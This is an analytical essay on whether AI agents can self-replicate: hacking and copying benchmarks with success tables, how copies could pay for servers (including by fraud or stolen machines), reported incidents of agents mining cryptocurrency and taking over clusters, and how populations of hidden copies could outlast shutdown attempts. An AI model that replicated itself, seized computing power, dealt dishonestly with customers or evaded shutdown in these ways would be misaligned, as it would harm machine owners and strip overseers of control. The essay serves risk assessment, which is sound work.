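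Hintze's results don't quite establish his inference that models small enough to run locally can't yet write the means of their own replication. Qwen3.6 27B succeeded, and in compressed form it would need no more memory than Gemma 3 27B, which he ran locally and which failed. Most of the larger local models also had only one conversation in which to succeed. A newer Qwen model of the same size failed, so neither size nor age determines whether a model succeeds. Writing a short training program is also a different task from building a harness that can attack computers. But the results suggest that some models of about 30 billion parameters can now supply part of the skill themselves.

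The models that Hintze bred from his own first genome needed no such skill because another AI had supplied it. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, wrote that genome and the box, and ran every experiment under his supervision. (When he asked it for a genome directly, its provider's content filter blocked the request.) The replicators can do almost nothing except recite their own programs. A system that takes great ability to design may therefore need almost none to run, and its designer can be an AI.

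## Do these skills depend on general capability?

Stronger models have mostly done better at replication, but they have also done better at nearly everything else, so this alone doesn't show that replication depends on general ability. If replication does depend on it, a model's success should follow its overall score regardless of which company trained it, and training narrowly on hacking or server administration should help little. If the skills are separable, models with the same overall score could differ a lot at replication, and narrow training should work. There is some evidence for both views.

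### Newer models and higher scores

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade ran its break-in-and-copy test on six commercial models, three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5. All six used the same type of harness against the same target and tried to install the same Qwen weights, so this comparison is fairer than the one among the open-weight models. The table leaves out refusals and adds each model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

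| Model | Released | Index score | Full control of target | Copied the weights | Started the model | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.1 | 36 of 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 149.6 | 37 of 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 155.6 | 35 of 36 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 45 of 47 | 20 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
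| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 149.8 | 77 of 85 | 22 | 1 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 156.2 | 34 of 36 | 29 | 12 | 12 (33%) |

The two models that score above 155 on the index did far better than the four at or below 150. GPT-5.1 came out three months after GPT-5 but scored no higher on the index and was no better at producing a working copy. This is what one would expect if general ability matters rather than how new a model is.

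The comparison between companies, however, suggests that these skills don't closely track general capability. Opus 4.5 has almost the same index score as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, yet it made 6 working copies in 37 runs, while the two OpenAI models made none in 132. Opus 4.6 scores slightly lower than GPT-5.4 but succeeded more than twice as often. Chance is unlikely to produce gaps this large. The index has intervals 8 to 11 points wide for these models, but error in the index would explain the gaps only if it underrated the Claude model in both comparisons.

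Reluctance might explain part of the gap. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it may also have made less than a full attempt in some of the runs that Palisade counted as compliant.

Most of the improvement between releases came in the routine work of copying the weights and starting the model after the break-in. All six models gained full control of the target in at least 90% of runs, but Opus 4 copied the weights in only 8 of 36, and GPT-5 never managed to start the model. The target was easy to break into, so a harder one might have revealed differences at that stage too. Still, in 2025 these models mainly lacked the ability to move a very large file and get unfamiliar software running, which few people would call a test of general intelligence.

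Even if replication depends on general capability, it may not need general intelligence. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 on the index, more than five points above Opus 4.6, so whatever level of capability this test requires was already below that of the best models. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that completed Anthropic's sequence on simulated Android devices, scores 152.7. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. If replication follows the index, open-weight models should match each new success rate set by closed models within months, although those open-weight models may be too large to fit on most machines.

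### One factor behind many scores

Whether a model's ability to replicate should track its general capability score depends partly on why models have general scores. Researchers study this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many test scores. Psychologists have long used it on people, who tend to do well on one mental test if they do well on others.

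Language models show the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores according to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. An earlier study of 29 models, Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead, roughly corresponding to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The number of factors a study finds depends partly on the statistical rule used to choose it, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

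*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the analysis most relevant to replication because it includes four benchmarks of professional or agentic work. One of them, Terminal-Bench, tests tasks at a computer's command line, where a replicating agent would do most of its work. Zhu extracted three factors from the scores of 96 model configurations on all 12 benchmarks, and the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. He then predicted scores on each work benchmark from the others. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement reversed with some other prediction methods, so the extra factors add little, if anything.

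None of these studies included a replication test. If replication follows the same pattern as the work benchmarks, a general score should predict it fairly well, though differences like the one between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could still occur.

Part of the common factor reflects the passage of time. A model from 2019 will score below a model from 2025 on almost any test, which produces high correlations even between tests that have little in common. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, which show a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowers that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true drop could be zero. Palisade's results have the same problem on a smaller scale, since Opus 4.6 differs from Opus 4 both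 in general ability and in whatever Anthropic trained it to do in the nine months between them.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Ilić and Gignac raise a similar doubt when they ask whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, since a student who has crammed for every exam will also get good marks in every subject.

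Epoch's analysis offers a little evidence for the contingent world. Besides the general component, it found a weaker second one, on which models score high if they are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models, including Opus 4, scored highest on it, and GPT-5 scored lowest. This second component is only borderline significant, but it matches Palisade's results, in which Claude models replicated more often than OpenAI models with similar general scores. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and that training may well have carried over to installing a model on a server.

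If replication skills had to be trained specifically rather than arising from general capability, that wouldn't obviously make the world safer. Developers would still have commercial reasons to train most of these skills, because customers want agents that can set up servers and fix broken installations.

### A small model level with a large one

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33% of runs, the result that most suggests these skills are separate from general capability. Epoch's table has no score for Qwen3.6-27B, but it lists a hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation, at 144.1, about 12 points below GPT-5.4. If a model near that level can replicate as well as GPT-5.4, general capability can't matter very much.

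The tie is weaker evidence than it looks. With 48 runs for Qwen3.6-27B and 36 for GPT-5.4, the 95% intervals are about 22% to 47% and 20% to 50%, so the true rates could differ by around 20 percentage points in either direction. The two models also had different tasks. The Qwen model was copying itself and delegated the copying to a second agent that started with an empty context. GPT-5.4 did everything in one session and had to install the much larger 122-billion-parameter model.

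They also failed at different stages. GPT-5.4 gained full control of the target in 94% of runs, compared with 58% for the Qwen model. Of the runs that got that far, the Qwen model completed the task in 16 of 28 and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 34. The stronger model was clearly better at breaking in, which required finding the weakness for itself. The smaller model may have caught up because it had a smaller file to copy and a fresh start. With the same harness and the same file, GPT-5.4 might have done much better than the Qwen model.

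Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3.5-35B provide better evidence that hacking ability is separate from general capability. Their index scores are within about a point of each other, yet Opus 4 gained full control in every run and the Qwen model did so in 9 of 25 runs. The harnesses differed here as well, but a gap that large suggests that models with similar general scores can differ greatly in hacking ability.

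### Training for one kind of task

A more direct test is to train a model on one family of tasks and see how much it improves. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li and colleagues (2026), a team of seven, further trained three open-weight models on computer security work. The best one scored 63.24% on CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities, and ranked tenth on the public leaderboard on 1 September 2026. They report that all three ranked first among models of comparable size. A small team can therefore use narrow training to make a model much better at hacking than would be expected for its size.

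Reproducing a known vulnerability is only one part of breaking into a machine, and breaking in is only one part of replication. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that training on one part will help with the others. It tested models specially trained in software engineering on a set of security tasks. The two kinds of work seem to need similar skills, since both involve reading code, running commands and interpreting errors. Yet the model with 7 billion parameters solved none of the tasks, and the one with 32 billion did worse than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

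This result is evidence against the deep world, where training on one kind of task should have helped with the other. It also makes a narrow replicator harder to build cheaply, because the model would need separate practice in breaking in, installing software and keeping it running. *Cyber-Zero* also found that security performance rose steadily with model size, so scale still matters even with narrow training.

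Several moderate skills might still be enough for replication if something else joins them together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, for dangerous capabilities in general, moderate abilities may support effective action within a suitable workflow, and that a high score on reasoning doesn't establish that a system can plan or adapt. Palisade cites a finding by AISLE that small open-weight models with well-built harnesses can match frontier models on some hacking tasks. No experiment seems to have trained a small model on the whole replication chain and checked whether its success rose while its general score stayed the same.

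A model that had practised every family of tasks in the chain would also be broader than "specialised" suggests. It would know networking, several operating systems, a good deal of programming and perhaps how to deal with customer support. It could still be very bad at law or chemistry, so it wouldn't be generally intelligent, but much of its usefulness would come from breadth within computing.

### Three levels of adaptation

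People who think replication needs general intelligence usually have adaptation in mind, but the word covers tasks of very different difficulty.

Retrying after an error is the easiest level of adaptation, and researchers have tested it many times. Agents can do it, but not consistently. One Fudan agent kept repairing its own program until it worked, while an agent in the cluster test only repeated itself. A harness can detect repetition, as the Toronto worm's did, so retrying needs general capability only to the extent that the next thing to try is hard to find.

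Handling an unfamiliar machine is harder, and researchers have tested it only in part. Palisade gave Qwen3.5-122B a series of targets with different weaknesses. The model gained full control of the first target in 64% of runs and of the later ones in 94% and 96%. In at least 17 runs, it took full control of the second target without the login step the researchers had expected, because the weakness offered a more direct route. The later weaknesses may have been easier to exploit, but the model evidently wasn't relying on one memorised attack. Fewer runs ended in a working copy, though, because more failed during the handover and copying.

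Opus 4.6, the most successful model in the test, was also the one that most often downloaded the weights instead of copying them. This is weak evidence that stronger models are quicker to find alternatives, since it comes from one behavior of one model.

It is hard to know how unfamiliar these machines were to the models. The four rented machines in Palisade's chain all ran Ubuntu, a very common operating system that the models have probably read an enormous amount about. Epoch AI points out that people outside the developers don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. There is better evidence of adaptation from the Toronto worm, which exploited weaknesses published after its model was trained, and from Anthropic's test, in which a 9-billion-parameter model installed software on eight types of hardware. Neither model was close to human level in general,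 so this level of adaptation doesn't seem to require general intelligence, at least when the machine is passive and the agent has documentation.

None of these experiments tested the hardest level, which is responding to opponents who change tactics over months. The closest thing to an opponent was the automated process in the cluster test, which followed one fixed rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet combine several capabilities in sequence over long periods in the real world, which a loss of control would require.

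The case for general intelligence is strongest when a system has to adapt to an intelligent opponent, because a specialised system fails in situations its training didn't cover, and the opponent will look for those situations. Defenders might freeze its payments, change how an identity check works or ask a cloud company to watch for its patterns of activity, and the system would have to handle each of these without practice. But this argument assumes a determined opponent. A system that faces only the automatic defences on neglected machines may never need to adapt this much.

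### Long chains and small errors

Another argument for general ability is that small errors multiply over a long chain. With ten steps at 90% each, an agent's chance of finishing is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

and with ten steps at 99% each it is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A modest improvement in an agent's success rate at each step can turn it from one that usually fails a task into one that usually succeeds, and the effect grows with the number of steps. At 90% per step, an agent has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing about 69, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets it complete about ten times as many steps.

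In Palisade's tests, Opus 4 copied the weights in 8 of the 35 runs where it found them, started the model in 4 of those 8, and got an answer from it in 2 of those 4, so its overall success rate was 0.23 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 85% of the time at every step and 81% of the time overall. A sudden jump in end-to-end success therefore doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. A low score can also be poor reassurance, because fixing a few weak steps may be enough to produce a high one.

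Real replication would need a much longer chain of steps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an estimate that an agent would have to handle tasks that take a person weeks. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes half of the time. Palisade cites METR's finding that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would reach about 26 hours by October 2026 and two 40-hour weeks around spring 2027. This extrapolation is crude, and most of the software tasks behind it don't involve anyone working against the agent, but it suggests that task length alone won't rule out replication for long.

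The usual reply is that an agent can retry the steps it gets wrong. If it notices each failure, one retry with the same chance of success raises the success rate of each step from 90% to 99%. The chance of completing all ten steps then rises from 35% to 90%, even though the model is no better at the work itself.

Checkpoints help even more on long chains of steps. A checkpoint is a saved state that lets the agent resume from its last success. Suppose a chain has 100 steps and the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each one. If it had to start over after every error, it would need about 376,000 step attempts on average to finish. If it saved its progress after every step, it would need about 111. Programmers have long known how to build checkpoints into software, so a harness can supply much of the persistence that a model lacks.

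How much retries help depends on whether the agent notices its failures. If it notices only half of them, one retry raises a 90% step to 94.5%, and the ten-step chain succeeds about 57% of the time, compared with 90% if it notices them all. A harness can catch obvious failures, but it is harder to check automatically whether the agent has misjudged what kind of machine it is on. A general understanding of the situation probably matters more for catching that kind of mistake.

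Retries also achieve little when every attempt fails for the same reason. GPT-5.1 took full control of the target in 77 runs and never produced a working copy. If each of those runs had a 10% chance of success, 77 failures in a row would happen about once in 3,000 such experiments. The model or its harness probably had some consistent fault that retrying the same approach wouldn't have fixed.

An agent also can't undo some errors, such as a mistaken payment or an intrusion that a defender has noticed. Such errors are one reason to believe Uuk and colleagues, who describe a substantial gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. The tests so far have mostly involved steps that an agent can repeat, where a good harness can make up for a mediocre model. A real replicator would also face steps where it has to judge correctly the first time.

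## Can an agent pay for its own servers?

An agent that rents its computers has to keep paying for them, or the cloud company will switch them off and even a perfectly installed copy will stop running. In the AI Security Institute's component tests, the models of 2025 did best at obtaining money and computing power. But nobody in those tests had to decide whether to give an AI real money, and that decision may be the hardest obstacle for an agent that tries to operate legally.

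### The monthly bill

Suppose a suitable GPU rents for $2 an hour. This is a round number for illustration, since prices vary with the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract. One GPU then costs

$2 × 24 = $48 a day, or $1,440 for 30 days.

A copy that earns exactly the $1,440 a month it needs for server rent survives but never multiplies. To start a second copy and pay for its first 30 days, it has to earn another $1,440. If it earns $2,880 a month, it can do this after one month. If it earns $1,800, it has only $360 left over each month, so it needs four months. These figures change in proportion to the rental price, so at $3 an hour the copy would need $2,160 a month to break even.

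A new copy can start with less than a month's rent if the cloud company charges by the hour. It needs enough to last until its first customer pays, which is $480 if that takes ten days. A copy that runs well but earns nothing loses more money than one that fails to install. Palisade's copies took about an hour each, so a failed installation would waste roughly $2 in rent.

The server bill depends heavily on the size of the model. The table uses illustrative prices of $2 an hour for each 80 GB GPU and $0.40 an hour for a 24 GB gaming card.

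| Model | Hardware | Per day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits | One gaming card | $9.60 | $288 |
| 27 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | One 80 GB GPU | $48 | $1,440 |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits | Five 80 GB GPUs | $240 | $7,200 |

GLM-5.2 would have to earn 25 times as much as the smallest model in the table to keep running. A more capable model can probably earn more, but not necessarily 25 times more, so the most capable model may not be the one that can most easily pay for its own servers.

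Agents could lower their costs by sharing a GPU. A single running model can answer requests from several harnesses at once, so ten agents sharing a $48-a-day GPU would each pay $4.80 a day, though each would work more slowly. An agent could also pay a company for each request to its model, as the text-file agents in *Personality self-replicators* do, and would then spend almost nothing while idle.

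None of these bills is large compared with human wages. A person earning the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour makes $48 in less than seven hours. A system that could do ordinary paid work day and night would easily cover the rent of one GPU, if it could find people to pay it.

### Proving who is paying

Renting a server usually requires a payment method and sometimes proof of identity, as the Albanian news site Albeu notes in its summary of a TechCrunch report. A bank has to establish who its customer is before it issues a card, so a cloud company that accepts the card is partly relying on the bank's identity check. An AI can't legally open an account in its own name.

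Better image generators can produce more convincing forgeries than the crude ones that failed RepliBench's identity check, but checks that use more than the document are harder to pass. A supplier can ask the customer's bank whether the account is real, or monitor how the customer behaves after signing up.

Businesses are building identity checks for agents. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* describes a system that the credit agency Experian launched in April 2026 to let shops trust agents that buy things for people. It ties each agent to a verified person, issues a token for each transaction and keeps a register that scores agents on their behaviour. If cloud companies required such a token, an agent with nobody behind it would be easy to spot, but one whose owner had knowingly lent it an identity would still pass the check.

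An agent doesn't need a bank's approval to pay in cryptocurrency, because anyone who holds a wallet's secret key can spend from it. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents that hold such keys, manage digital assets and can pay for their own computing on decentralised networks, without permission from any single human authority. This lets an agent pay suppliers that accept cryptocurrency and don't ask who is paying, but the agent still needs a source of money.

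In a late-2026 report on what he calls sovereign agents, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends new laws to strengthen identity checks and payment systems, according to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*. Stricter checks would raise the skill an agent needs to rent machines, but they would do little about an agent that steals computing power or has a human sponsor.

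### What agents have earned

A simulated business is the easiest place for an agent to make a profit. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in cash and stock at the end of its five runs. The one person who tried the task ended with about $840. But Claude's worst run lost money, ending at $476.

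The failures came from poor adaptation. Agents assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, then struggled to recover from the mistake. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, found that the daily fee was still being charged and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

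Newer models do much better. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year on the second version of the test. That is a profit of about $21 a day, less than half the illustrative rent of one 80 GB GPU. The comparison is rough, because the vending machine limits what even a perfect agent could earn, and a capable agent might run several machines. Claude Opus 4.6 also made some of its profit dishonestly, for example by promising a customer a refund and not sending it. Real customers could complain to the payment company.

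In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose products, set prices and talked to customers, while Andon's staff restocked the shelves. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, sold metal cubes at a loss, and let customers talk it into discounts.

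In a second phase, described by Anthropic in December 2025, newer Claude models mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The Toronto worm's harness also supplied discipline that the model lacked. But the procedures didn't protect the agent from people who set out to exploit it. When *The Wall Street Journal* put a version of the shop in its newsroom, journalists persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

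The agent in these experiments had more than human labour to help it. Anthropic also supplied the premises, the starting money and a building full of people curious about buying from an AI, and nobody charged the agent for its own computing. An agent starting a business alone would have to find these things and pay for its computing itself, which is a large part of what makes business hard.

An agent could earn money from freelance work, much of which needs only a computer, but the results depend heavily on the kind of work. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *SWE-Lancer* from 1,488 software tasks for which freelancers had been paid a total of $1 million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed tasks worth about $400,000, many of which involved choosing the best of several freelancers' proposals. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of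 work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators judged that the best agent, Manus, produced work a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of projects, worth $1,720 out of about $144,000.

Nobody paid the agents in either test. Manus's notional earnings of $1,720 would rent one GPU for about 36 days at $2 an hour. To earn that money from real clients, it would have needed 240 of them to give it a project, and it would have failed 234 of them. Freelance sites publish reviews, so clients would have stopped hiring it long before the 240th project. An honest business depends on its reputation, so an agent running one can't make up for a low success rate with more attempts.

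*SWE-Lancer* suggests that a model with one marketable skill could do enough work to pay for its servers many times over, even if it were bad at other work such as animation. The paid work itself may therefore not take general intelligence. But neither test covers the rest of a freelancer's job, including winning the client's trust, working out what a vague request means and dealing with a dispute. These take a broader understanding of people, though a narrow agent that always sold the same small service might need little of it. The models tested are also all well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current agents could earn.

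Some developers have skipped the tests and given agents wallets. The best-known example is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose agents pay for their servers and models from a cryptocurrency wallet and stop running when the money is gone. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, Conway's developers said they had built an AI that could support itself, reproduce and evolve without human intervention. Hayum discusses the platform in his CNAS report and points out that agents' abilities were still limited at the time but have advanced considerably since.

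How long such an agent survives is poor evidence that it can support itself. With $1,440 from its creator, it could run for 30 days at $2 an hour without earning anything, and gifts from onlookers would keep it going longer. To show that an agent supports itself, its developers would have to separate what customers paid from what supporters gave, and count every hour of human help. The claim about Conway comes from the people selling the platform and deserves much less weight than the results from *Project Vend*, whose organisers published their agent's losses.

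### Fraud, stolen machines and willing helpers

Fraud could bring in far more than running a vending machine. METR (2024) considered scams in which criminals impersonate a business contact by email and ask for a payment. It estimated that AI agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of that market. Even $100 million would rent about 5,700 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour. The estimate doesn't cover how likely agents are to get this money. They would be competing with experienced criminals, and banks can freeze or reverse payments.

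Fraud also suits a system of modest skill better than honest work does. A swindler can send the same message to thousands of people and needs only a few to respond, and the rest don't leave reviews that warn the next target. An agent that succeeds one time in a hundred might therefore do well at fraud, though it would fail as a freelancer. It would still have to turn the proceeds into something a server company accepts. It would also have to keep changing its approach as banks and police learn to recognise it, so it would need a broader range of skills the longer the fraud went on.

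A worm that runs on the GPUs of the machines it captures, like the one Clark describes, needs no income to break even. This is why Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* describes the server bill as a real obstacle but not an absolute barrier. This route requires hacking skill, and narrow training has worked best for that so far.

An agent needs the least skill when a human helps it. Someone who wants an AI to spread can open the account, pass the identity check and pay the bill, and a committed hobbyist could afford $1,440 a month. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* describes meeting people, "some of them quite well-resourced", who said they intended to release swarms of self-sustaining agents. Some thought of it as performance art, and others were convinced that mere computation could never be unsafe.

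Agents can also ask strangers for money. In 2025, the agents in AI Village, a public experiment that gives several models a shared task, raised about $2,000 for charity in around a month, enough to rent one GPU for six weeks. But the donors were giving to well-known charities, people watching the experiment could advise the agents, and the organisers ran the computers. People might give less to an agent raising money for its own servers, though a few enthusiasts might give more.

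Whether sponsored copies count as ARA depends on whether the agent persuaded the sponsor to pay. If it did, it obtained the resources itself, which meets that part of the 2023 definition. An agent whose sponsor volunteered hasn't shown that it can earn money, and its copies will stop running when the sponsor loses interest, though they could do damage before then.

### Copies on the developer's own machines

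A company that develops AI already has the weights, the running software and the large GPUs that a replica needs, and it pays for the servers. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised self-copying may be more feasible in an environment built to run powerful models, according to Albeu.

Gray's argument is especially strong for closed models. An agent inside the company can skip exfiltration. It might need only permission to start another job, which the agents in the cluster experiments had. Extra copies are also harder to notice on a cluster that runs thousands of legitimate copies than on an office computer.

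Recent incidents show agents misusing computing power that their developers owned. A team affiliated with Alibaba noticed a burst of security alerts from its training servers and at first treated it as an ordinary break-in. The team's own agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted GPUs to mining cryptocurrency, though no prompt had asked for either, according to PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue Are Becoming Increasingly* (2026). Mining isn't replication, but this was an unprompted attempt to turn someone else's computing power into something that can be spent. Mining requires no customers, no reputation and very little skill, but on rented machines the coins are usually worth less than the rent.

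The more serious case happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents under test broke into Hugging Face. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said the same agents also took over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe it more narrowly, as a takeover of the cluster running the agents' evaluation. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he is probably better placed to know how far it went. On either account, the agents gained control of machines suitable for running more agents, and they didn't have to earn any money to do it. Hugging Face's systems were compromised from 11 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July.

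An agent that controls a cluster is still some way from becoming a population of copies that serves its own ends. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, which had both happened by October 2026, from full escape and "insider infiltration", which it describes as hypothetical but perhaps near. The company that owns the cluster is also more likely to notice misuse than the owner of a hacked office computer, because it employs people who know what its GPUs should be doing, and GPUs are scarce enough that other teams want them. The Alibaba team, for example, found its agent because of alerts.

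The skill this route takes depends on what the developer allows. An agent needs almost none if it is allowed to start jobs freely, but it needs to be a good hacker if it has to break through internal controls. Hiding the copies from the company's engineers for months would require the agent to understand how a large organisation works and what its staff would find odd.

Of the ways an agent could get computing power, earning money honestly is the most likely to require broad competence, though selling a single well-chosen service might be enough. The other ways mainly require one narrow skill or a human who is willing to pay.

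## Can copies outlast attempts to shut them down?

An agent that has found computing power will eventually lose some of it, because owners wipe hacked machines, cloud companies close accounts and hardware breaks. The population survives if its copies make new ones faster than people remove the old ones, so no single copy has to survive all of this. A flu virus persists in the same way, even though every patient eventually recovers or dies.

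Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people that one patient infects. For an agent, it is the average number of new working copies that one copy makes before someone removes it:

reproduction number = attempts before removal × success rate per attempt.

The population tends to grow if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before it is shut down, and it dies out if the average is below one. Three of the success rates from Palisade's tests show how many attempts a copy would need to reach an average of one.

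| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts needed to exceed one | Average new copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 17 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 4 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 2 | 1.62 |

A weak replicator can therefore make up for its lack of skill by lasting longer. Each of Palisade's copies took about an hour to make. If failed attempts take as long, 17 attempts fit into less than a day.

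These numbers overstate how easy replication is, because the success rates come from targets that the researchers had made vulnerable. Suppose a copy goes unnoticed for ten days, the median time that Palisade cites for intrusions, and makes an attempt every hour. With a 33% success rate, its 240 attempts would leave about 79 new copies on average. If its success rate against real machines were a hundredth of that, it would leave an average of 0.79, and the population would die out. Nobody has measured the real rate, and the experimental rate could well be a hundred times too high because the experiment had no defenders.

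### Luck, growth and recovery

A reproduction number above one doesn't guarantee survival. With 20 attempts at 6% each, a copy makes 1.2 new copies on average, but it has a 0.94²⁰, or 29%, chance of making none. If it makes only one, that copy faces the same odds. Let *q* be the probability that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. Each of the 20 attempts must either fail or start a line that itself dies out, so

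*q* = (0.94 + 0.06*q*)²⁰.

The solution below one is about 0.67, so about two-thirds of such lines die out even though each copy leaves more than one successor on average. If someone released ten copies in separate places, all ten lines would die out only about 2% of the time (0.67¹⁰).

For a larger population, it is easier to work with daily rates. Suppose each copy makes 0.2 new copies a day on average and has a 0.1 chance per day of removal. The time the population takes to double is

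ln 2 ÷ (0.2 − 0.1) ≈ 7 days.

If the average copy lasts ten days and makes a new one every five, the reproduction number is 2, and one copy would become about a thousand in ten weeks. Anthropic's estimate for small models on television boxes also implies doubling times of days, if every installation works and nobody removes a copy.

Defenders can change the outcome by finding copies faster. If they raised the removal rate from 0.1 to 0.3 a day, the population would halve every week, and a thousand copies would fall to one in about ten weeks. A one-day sweep that removed 95% of the copies would set the population back by only 30 days if copying and removal then continued at their original daily rates.

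The population also runs out of machines to spread to. If the reproduction number starts at 2, it falls to 1 once half of the suitable machines have a copy or no longer have the weakness. Since few machines have both a large GPU and a usable weakness, a replicator that spreads by hacking could reach this limit early.

### When copies fail together

All of this assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is unlikely for identical copies.

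Take the case of 20 attempts at 6% again, but suppose the 6% is an average over two kinds of network. In 6% of networks, every machine has a weakness that the agent can use, and in the rest none does. Each copy makes all its attempts in one network. The average is still 1.2 new copies, but now 94% of copies make none and a lucky few make 20. The equation becomes

*q* = 0.94 + 0.06*q*²⁰,

and the line dies out about 98% of the time instead of 67%. The same average success rate can therefore belong to a replicator with a fair chance of survival or to one with almost none. Tests that report only an average don't distinguish them.

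Once defenders can recognise one copy, they can share the signs and look for them everywhere. They may also be better placed to learn than the copies are. A captured replica contains the weights, the harness and usually the instructions, so defenders can run it repeatedly in a sealed laboratory and see how it reacts. A copy that they have removed can't tell the others how they found it.

An agent that adapts can weaken this advantage. The Toronto worm's ability to use newly published flaws is a small example, but the worm relied on public documents that defenders could also read. An agent would find it much harder to work out why its copies keep disappearing with no document to consult.

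### METR's case that hidden copies could survive

In a 2024 analysis of what it called rogue replication, METR looked for something that would reliably stop a population of AI agents from growing very large outside human control, and found no decisive barrier. Authorities would try to shut the agents down, but METR thought the agents could spread over many hidden groups of computers with no single centre. After speaking to specialists, it concluded that agents that competently used known methods of staying anonymous could probably hide most of these groups.

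Copies could outlast attempts to shut them down if most of them stayed hidden. If authorities found and shut down 30% of the copies in a population that doubles every week, the rest would make up the loss in less than four days. To shrink the population, authorities would have to find and shut down more than half of the copies every week.

METR's conclusion rests on expert judgement, since nobody has run the experiment, and it depends heavily on what "competently" means. Suppose each hidden group has a 1% chance per day of making a mistake that reveals it. If a mistake reveals only that group, the average group lasts 100 days, which leaves plenty of time to set up another. If any mistake reveals all the groups, a population of 100 groups has a 63% chance of losing everything on the first day (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). So the agents could be somewhat careless in running each group, but they would have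 to be very good at keeping the groups separate, even as the population grew. That takes planning across the whole population, which none of the replication experiments has tested.

People own nearly all the world's GPUs and decide who gets new ones. If rogue agents became a recognised problem, manufacturers and cloud companies could check their customers more carefully, and the agents' share of the world's computing power would probably shrink. This would limit their growth but might not eliminate copies that were already hidden.

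### What takedowns have achieved

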